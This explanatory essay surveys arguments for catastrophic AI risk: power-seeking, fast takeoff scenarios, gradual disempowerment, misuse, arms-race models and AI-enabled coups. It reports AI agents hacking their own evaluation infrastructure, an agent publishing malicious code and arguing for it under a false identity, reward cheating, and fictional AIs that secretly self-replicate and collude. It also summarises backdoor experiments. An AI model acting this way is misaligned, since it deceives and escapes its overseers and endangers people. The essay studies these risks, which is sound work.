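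Another problem is that people using the method reach very different answers. Among the reviewers Open Philanthropy invited, Soares put the total above 77% and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%, while David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Listing the premises helps them find where they disagree, but it doesn't help anyone else decide whose estimate to believe.

### Would the machines want that much power?

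In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the support for premises 3 and 4, but not the multiplication. Both premises rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, a machine must want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

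Some researchers have tried to prove that machines would tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting. An agent that lets people switch it off can reach only one future state, but an agent that stays on can reach many. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the best reward is more often in a state the agent can reach only by staying on. In this sense, most goals give an agent reason to avoid being switched off.

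Thorstad replies with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, the same theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there, and the danger would be easy to fix. A clever agent would presumably see that all those states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Thorstad adds that training doesn't assign goals by shuffling them, just as it isn't merely luck that a person who helps an old lady across the street doesn't want to rob her.

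These objections are strong against the claim that the danger follows from the logic of goals alone, but weaker against evidence about how training shapes real systems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. But a sensible answer in a conversation is poor evidence of how a system will behave while trying to get a high score on a long task.

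In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face and gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. The incident shows that capable systems may break serious rules to get a good score, but not that they would seek permanent power over humanity.

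### The fast version returns

By 2025 AI was writing a growing share of the code at the companies that develop it, and the idea of machines improving machines seemed less remote. That April, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AIs take over its research during 2027. By autumn, hundreds of thousands of copies of one system are making a year's worth of progress every week. The company then finds evidence that this system is misaligned and planning to pass its own goals on to its successor.

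The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and builds a safer system. In the other, it carries on because a Chinese project is only months behind. The American and Chinese AIs each gain their government's trust, then secretly agree to design a joint successor that serves neither country. The successor builds a robot economy and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

*AI 2027* combines a fast intelligence explosion with two rivals that stay close. The AIs take more than two years to gain control, mostly in public and with official approval. They don't need to build a secret weapon in a week, as the machine in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario did.

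*AI 2027* presented 2027 as an especially likely year for its main events, but some of its authors expected them later. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and by the end of 2025 he had moved it to about 2030. In spring 2026 he and his colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. These revisions change the estimate of how long people have to prepare, but don't affect whether the events could happen in that order.

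Yudkowsky and Soares made the most extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that engineers train modern AI without designing its goals, so those goals will be only loosely related to what the training rewarded. For example, evolution favored human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly develop goals that no longer involve people.

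Their example is a fictional AI called Sable, whose makers set it to work on famous mathematical problems. It secretly copies itself to other computers. It doesn't start an intelligence explosion straight away, because it can't be sure a smarter successor would share its goals. Instead it releases a disease that causes cancer, and people give AI more and more computers and laboratories to search for treatments. Sable keeps enough people alive to do its work until robots can replace them.

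So the book does not strictly need step 2, but it does need a sharp difference between AIs that are too weak to win and one that can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once something goes wrong in space. In her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that this assumes today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them is no help. Her objection is strong if capabilities grow gradually, because each system then resembles the one before. But even a small difference could matter a great deal if it let an AI win a fight that the previous one would have lost.

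### What Christiano believes now

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'*, Field's (2026) report for Forbes Australia, also quotes him as seeing meaningful risks within six to twelve months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the American armed forces.

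Christiano said any number would be a subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and he hoped precautions would make it much lower. In September he had estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he put the one-year risk closer to 10% than 1%, in an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

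He now accepts steps 1 and 2 in nearly their original form. In the interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued at its current pace. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) gives essentially Good's reason, the feedback loop from automated AI research. Superintelligence within a year would leave little time for the economy to double over four years first, as he had expected.

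Recent evidence led him to raise his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about two thirds in two months, though he had low confidence in the data. He thought AI had made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the whole field had in the previous decade. Infobae also reports his example of a test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which AI's success rate had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

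Christiano has not gone back to step 3. He thinks there could be billions of AI systems within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also fears that spies would steal a leading company's most powerful system, which would leave at least two projects with it. He worries about the lead that AIs as a group would have over people. For step 4, he points to hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons.

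His version of step 5 comes from his own work on training. A system that learns to seek high scores may cheat to get them, and when developers punish cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In Toronto, he gave the example of an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. The agent published malicious code, and when a person objected, it created a false identity to argue that the code was acceptable.

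Mowshowitz thinks a takeover could grow out of this kind of cheating. The surest way to get a high score on a very hard task may be to control the grading. An AI might then have to control the company to avoid being caught, and eventually much more to stay safe. But he also lists ways the process could stop, such as an AI that gets its high score and wants nothing more. So the main gap in the argument is still Thorstad's question about how much power a machine would want.

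Christiano seems to have changed his mind more about speed than about how AI goes wrong. In 2019 he wrote that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the traditional story, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He now expects the speed described in the early argument but also the many AI systems described in his 2019 essay, so his view does not fit neatly into any column below.

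| | Early argument | *What failure looks like* | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often days to months from human level to superintelligence | Years of wide use, then perhaps a rapid collapse | Any speed, by 2070 | Probably fast, but an intelligence explosion is not essential |
| Number of AIs | One | Many | One or many | One is enough |
| Advantage needed | A decisive lead over people and all rival projects | No lead by any one system, because society can't manage without AI | Enough for misaligned systems to disempower almost everyone, alone or together | Superintelligence, which no human effort could defeat |
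| Source of bad goals | Designers specify the wrong goal | Training rewards what people can measure, and also rewards influence-seekers | Training uses imperfect measures, and developers can't easily check the result | Training produces wants that nobody chose |
| Warning time | Little or none | Years of smaller failures, but perhaps no clear alarm | Probably some, including very costly failures | Possibly years, but only one try at aligning a superintelligence |

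## Can AI cause catastrophe without seizing power at all?

AI could cause a catastrophe even if no machine or person controlled the world. Many smaller harms might together bring down a society that could have survived any one of them. People might lose their influence because nobody needed them any more, or someone might use AI to make a weapon that kills billions. These arguments drop step 4, and usually step 3 as well. They need weaker assumptions than the early argument, but most of them give less reason to think the damage would be permanent.

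### Collapse after many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the kind of disaster Bostrom described "decisive", because it comes from one abrupt event. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, adopts the same distinction and lists mass unemployment among the accumulative risks.

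Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals can break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume the government is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable from automated trading, crash. People riot, years of disinformation turn them against one another, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

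The harms are dangerous mainly because they interact. Suppose each failure in one part of society causes, on average, half a failure somewhere else. A single shock then leads to two failures in total. If the average rises to 0.9, the total rises to ten, and at 1 or above, failures can keep spreading until nothing is left to fail. A society could therefore become much more fragile over many years while daily life looked nearly normal, without any AI having a plan, a lead over its rivals or a wish to harm anyone.

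Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild. In her own example, most economies recovered within a few years.

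### What would show that it was happening?

Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. But she says researchers still don't know which signals would warn that a society is near the threshold.

Most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's story already exist to some degree, but that is only weak evidence for her hypothesis, because countries can live with fraud, propaganda and unemployment for decades. It would be more worrying if shocks of the same size began to do more damage than before, spread further or take longer to repair. That would be hard to establish, since large shocks are rare and no two are alike. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would be only weak evidence against her hypothesis.

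### When institutions stop needing people

Christiano's fear that society would pursue whatever is easy to measure is closely related to the idea of gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to carry out a massacre. According to the paper, this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

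In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell people coffee because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep their staff will lose business to companies that replace theirs. Students will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so employers will rely on AI even sooner.

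People might get richer for a while, through shares or government payments, even as their influence over the economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar progression from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Wages might be a misleading signal, because in one model Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

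Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that killed all its followers would have nobody left to spread it. That limit would disappear if AIs could invent ideas and pass them to one another. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later AI models. A few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

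"Gradual Disempowerment" compares a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to those that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention because they don't need their taxes. If the government also had automated police, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders. It would be tempted to neglect its citizens, but would not necessarily do so. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily.

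Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to correct one another, because fixing a problem in one can shift it to another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend for that income on a government that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a state that protected people from AI propaganda would gain more power over what they hear. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

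All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* therefore calls it a "Phase 2" problem, one that remains after people have solved alignment and prevented the worst misuse. It also warns that this "gradual" process might take only a few years.

### Couldn't owners and voters change course?

If AIs are obedient, their owners could tell them to do something else, and voters could elect a government that forced the change. A reader in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician could win by campaigning against the process. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such outcomes as about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It suggests that people could deal with the problems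 as they emerged, and argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI might increase people's effective control, since the AI could be less selfish and more competent than they are.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may see what is happening and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who holds back loses to those who don't. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. On ownership, they cite English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

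Their reply is most convincing about competition between countries, because no government can order a rival to stop. Within one country, a law can bind every company, so a working democracy has a good chance of protecting people's incomes. The landowners are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment, since many stayed rich. If shareholders kept control of AI and everyone else lost it, the result would be rule by a small group, which is a different danger.

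Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains more broadly that the theories of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include many ways in which one problem makes another worse, but very few in which people organise and fight back. This is largely fair. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but only as a reason for governments to watch them more closely. But resistance might not make the future safer. Jedlička thinks that the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the AI arrives.

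### Misuse and accidents

Some catastrophes could happen without a slow decline or a machine with its own goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. People may use AI to do harm, competition may push them to use it recklessly, organisations may have accidents, or the AI itself may go "rogue" and escape control.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) instead classifies AI risks by who is accountable. If no single group is, the type is diffusion of responsibility. If one group is, there are five more types, which depend on what the group expected and intended. Its AI may have a bigger effect than it expected, or a large effect that it expected but that turns out worse than expected. The group may have expected harm without intending it, which is wilful indifference. If it intended harm, the type is state weaponisation when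 it was acting for a state and criminal weaponisation when it was not.

Neither paper sorts its dangers by how capable the AI must be, but their examples allow a rough answer.

| Example | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Does it need human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design a germ | Malicious use | Criminal weaponisation | No, skill in biology may be enough |
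| Rival countries' automated defences start a war by mistake | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility | No |
| A dangerous research tool leaks from a laboratory | Organisational risks | Bigger than expected | No |
| Companies run by AI stop serving people | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility | Yes, or something close to it |
| An AI meant to help pursues the wrong goal and escapes control | Rogue AI | Worse than expected | Usually |

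*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that arguments about AI with bad goals typically assume human-level AI or superintelligence, while arguments about misuse and accidents can apply to much less capable AI. In 2022, for instance, researchers had an AI that designed medicines look for poisonous molecules instead. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons, though it could do almost nothing else. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals and find a way to use them.

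Hendrycks and colleagues base their example of an accidental war on the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market soon recovered, but if several countries let computers retaliate automatically, a false alarm could lead to a "flash war" before anyone had time to intervene. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. An automated system might have treated the warning as real.

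Military leaders might understand this and automate anyway. A leader who expects a 99% chance of losing a war without automation may prefer a 10% chance of human extinction with it. Rivals can reason the same way, and everyone ends up in more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think failing to stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

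The scientist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would provide, whoever uses it, and that people argue too much about whether it would go rogue. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom's earlier "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the idea that such technologies remain to be discovered. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses and "mirror" bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the usual molecules and might evade the immune systems of people and animals.

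A superintelligence might make discoveries in a few years that would have taken people centuries, and then help somebody with no training to use them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders wanted to end the world, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. Nielsen fears that AI would increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

The risk of a deliberate pathogen release grows with the number of people who can carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of releasing one in any year, the world could expect an attack about once every 330 years. If AI gave the same ability to a hundred times as many people, and each was just as likely to use it, the world could expect an attack about every three years.

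Developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this safeguard would last. Armies and open-source programmers would want versions with fewer restrictions and could build them with much the same techniques. He also cites an experiment in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars making a freely available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic germ. Nielsen even thinks that alignment work can increase the danger. For example, training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to sell to the public, and its success intensified the race to build more powerful systems.

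Nielsen's argument keeps steps 1 and 2 but does not need the rest. On his view, a world with many powerful AIs would be more dangerous, because more people could find and use a recipe for ruin. A singleton could suppress such recipes, which is one reason Bostrom thought a good singleton might be valuable.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that governments would respond as they have to earlier technologies, by screening DNA orders, watching dangerous groups and using AI for defence. This approach has usually worked, but it relies on surviving the early mistakes. It also has to keep working. *Against racing to AGI* points out that people might prevent catastrophic misuse for years and then fail when the technology or the people in charge change. Whether defence can keep up depends on which weapons are possible, and nobody can know that in advance. Alignment matters more than Nielsen suggests,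 because the defenders will need AI they can trust.

### What the weaker assumptions cost

An argument that omits steps 2, 3 and 4 depends on fewer doubtful claims and can include several separate ways for things to go wrong. But it loses the early argument's clear sequence of events, in which one machine gains a lead and uses it before anyone can respond. Critch and Russell's story of the "production web" is a good test of this trade-off.

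In the story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and soon the software can do the managers' jobs. Firms that insist on human workers close because they can't match their rivals' prices. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster that way. Eventually they can operate without human workers or customers. At first nearly everyone benefits from cheaper goods. Regulators try to audit the companies but can't follow their records, and by the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

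This still requires step 1, AI that can do almost any job, but not an intelligence explosion, a leading project or an AI that plans to take over. Economists could measure how much the automated companies sell to each other, and governments could test whether they can still shut some of those companies down.

The story is much vaguer about how people lose the ability to recover. Critch and Russell present what follows the turning point as only one possibility, and they offer more than one ending. In the best, people shut the companies down and endure decades of hardship and possibly famine. That would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover. In the worst endings, people fight the companies or die before they can organise a defence. But if people lose the war, the companies must be stronger than the world's armies, so the story again depends on much of step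 4. If people die without fighting, they must have failed to act for years while their water and air ran out. Bostrom's paperclip scenario doesn't require such a failure, because the AI wins before people have time to respond.

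## What if people, not machines, use AI to dominate the world?

The winner in steps 1 to 4 might be whoever owns an obedient machine, whether that is a government, a company or a few people inside either one. Some people who fear this want a country or company they trust to build such a machine first, while others think that trying to build one first is the main danger.

### How a race makes the winner careless

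Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how careful competing teams would be if finishing first mattered enormously. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

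The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is equally happy whoever succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum ability is 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. Both start with complete safety. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. But it now faces a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. That is a loss of 0.5 percentage points, half the size of the gain, so the team lowers its safety and its rival does the same.

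The teams keep cutting safety until both have a safety level of 0.5. Winning is then worth only half as much, because the winner's AI fails half the time, and a team would lose as much as it gained from a further cut. The chance of disaster is now 50%, but each team is still as likely to win as it was at the start. Both would have been better off if neither had made any cuts.

The same formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases in which the maximum ability is 1:

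| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's ability is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them usually increases the danger. Knowledge of the teams' abilities usually does too, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that knows a rival is close behind. However, if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can reduce the danger, since the winner will probably be an able team with little need to take risks.

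The model also supports having a lead, because a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one. When everyone's ability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2, but one that is 0.9 ahead has a level of 0.9. If either were any more careful, its rival could overtake it by dropping precautions.

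That doesn't show that teams should try to get ahead. The model fixes each team's ability at the start, so it leaves out what happens when one team hires more researchers or builds a larger data centre and its rivals respond by doing the same. The model also counts only accidents as disasters, so a dictator with a perfectly obedient machine would count as a success.

### Winning as national policy

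C. Maxwell Cade in 1966 and Eric Drexler in 1986 warned that a country might use advanced machines to dominate the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this fear into a plan for the United States in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI might then make a decade's progress in a year or less.

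Aschenbrenner's main evidence for step 4 was the Gulf War of 1991. He estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only months, might be just as decisive.

For six months to be worth 25 years, military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as usual. Factories would also have to turn the new designs into weapons at that speed. And China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons and could answer a conventional defeat by destroying American cities. Aschenbrenner replied that superintelligence might find ways to disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner could use it, though such an attack would have to succeed the first time.

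He wanted American companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take over the most advanced research. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moments, while a close race would force it to gamble. The Oxford model relates lead and safety in the same way. In his view, once the United States was clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

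*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Aschenbrenner repeatedly when describing the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country or company to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. Its authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the London company Conjecture. They contrast this belief with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect much the same progress but think nobody will be able to control the result, and a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without overturning world politics.

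So the first two groups can agree on steps 1 to 4 and still want opposite policies. If developers can keep a superintelligence obedient, a country has a strong reason to build one before its enemies do. If they can't, the country that builds it first starts the disaster. A supporter of the replacement doctrine rejects step 4 and thinks much less is at stake.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

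*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is about how countries would respond to a rival that was pulling ahead in AI. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They argued that China would notice the enormous data centres and would have reason to stop the project, whether it expected the Americans to lose control of their AI or to keep control and use it.

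Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expected each country to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country might first have spies spoil a rival's training run. If that failed, it might attack the data centre's power supply or cooling system with malware, and finally bomb the building. They thought this threat already existed and wanted governments to make it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

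In their plan, countries are safer when they know more about each other, because they can tell when a rival is still far from superintelligence. In the Oxford model, this knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. The two differ because teams in the model can respond only by cutting their own precautions, while countries can also threaten to stop the leader.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the RAND research organisation, objected that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens a country with retaliation only if it attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have countries attack a rival for developing a technology, which is closer to preventive war. Such attacks can also backfire. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret weapons programme.

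David Abecassis of MIRI raised a different problem. Deterrence needs a line that rivals can see a country approaching in time to act, and an intelligence explosion might not provide one. Hendrycks has suggested that the line could be an attempt to fully automate AI research. But automation has arrived gradually. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that by September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 90% of the code contributed at the company. There is no obvious moment when this becomes research without people, and outsiders would find the change even harder to detect.

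These objections are strong against sabotage as a lasting solution, but they do not remove the same difficulty from Aschenbrenner's plan. The more convincing the claim that a short lead will be decisive, the more reason China has to prevent that lead.

### Taking over from the inside

A country that wins the race could still lose its own democracy. *The three main doctrines* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides every other political and military authority. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), examines the danger in detail and argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

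People who want to seize power normally need help from many others. Soldiers must follow their orders and officials must keep the government running, and any of these people may refuse or warn somebody. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament, but members of an elite unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.6%. If AI lets the plotters manage with ten people, the chance rises to 60%. In reality people influence each other's decisions, and many wait to see who is winning, so the true figures would differ. But however people behave, replacing them with machines makes a plot less likely to be refused or exposed, because each soldier can decide whether to obey an order, while copies of one AI will probably all obey it.

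Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described several ways people might use AI to seize power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only the president. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI, so that military robots pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else knew what it could do.

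Only the plotters with sole access need a large technological lead over everyone else. A president who already commands the army needs only enough obedient machines to run it, even if other countries have equally good ones. People who doubt step 3 therefore still have reason to worry about a coup. A coup would give its leader control of one country, not the world, but if that country had a decisive strategic advantage, one person would then control that advantage.

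Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained AI models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But the models were following a simple trigger, and an AI organising a coup would need to hide something much more complicated.

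*AI-Enabled Coups* recommended that companies train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders check it for secret loyalties. It also said that no small group should have sole access to the most advanced systems, including those that companies use only internally. Governments, it said, should require military AI to obey the law rather than an individual, and should buy it from several suppliers so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not give anyone control of the whole army.

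An AI that refuses illegal orders would provide some of the protection that soldiers' consciences provide now. But it would have to decide which orders are illegal, perhaps during a disputed election, and its developers could not guarantee that it would decide correctly. Sharing powerful systems with more people gives spies and terrorists more chances to obtain them. Aschenbrenner expected a secret government project, which would be easier to protect from China than several competing companies but would put the most capable AI under a single chain of command.

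Business leaders have begun to discuss this danger openly. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman named two major risks from AI: people losing control of it, and too much power going to one person or company.

### Should careful people try to win?

OpenAI's founders argued in their early emails that careful people should build powerful AI before others did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now makes a less direct case for leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants a "Race to the Top" and isn't trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In this race, Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed, and others copy its precautions. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that this approach works best for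 the company in front, and that being in front "also accelerates the field".

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of rushing to build self-improving AI first, even though the company itself warns that people might lose control of such AI or that it might give a few people too much power. Signers include Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants development to stop; Guillaume Verdon, a prominent supporter of faster progress; and Émile Torres, one of the critics who traced the AI race to a bundle of ideologies. They agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved but would not agree on what should replace its strategy.

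Some of Anthropic's own decisions support the complaint. According to Mint, the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's warning in its share prospectus that precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The Oxford model rests on the same assumption.

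OpenAI has faced the same pressure. In 2025 it changed its safety rules so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people at leading AI companies wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the American government to help develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

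Leaders do sometimes give up part of their lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei said that by doing so it had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that another model was extremely good at hacking. These decisions don't fit the simple version of the race model, unless the companies thought an accident would hurt them more than losing a little time.

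A company can also set a good example without leading the field. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei is less absolute in his essay, where he writes that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. He thinks this is a bad trade if the precautions are inadequate.

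### What a six-week delay buys

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

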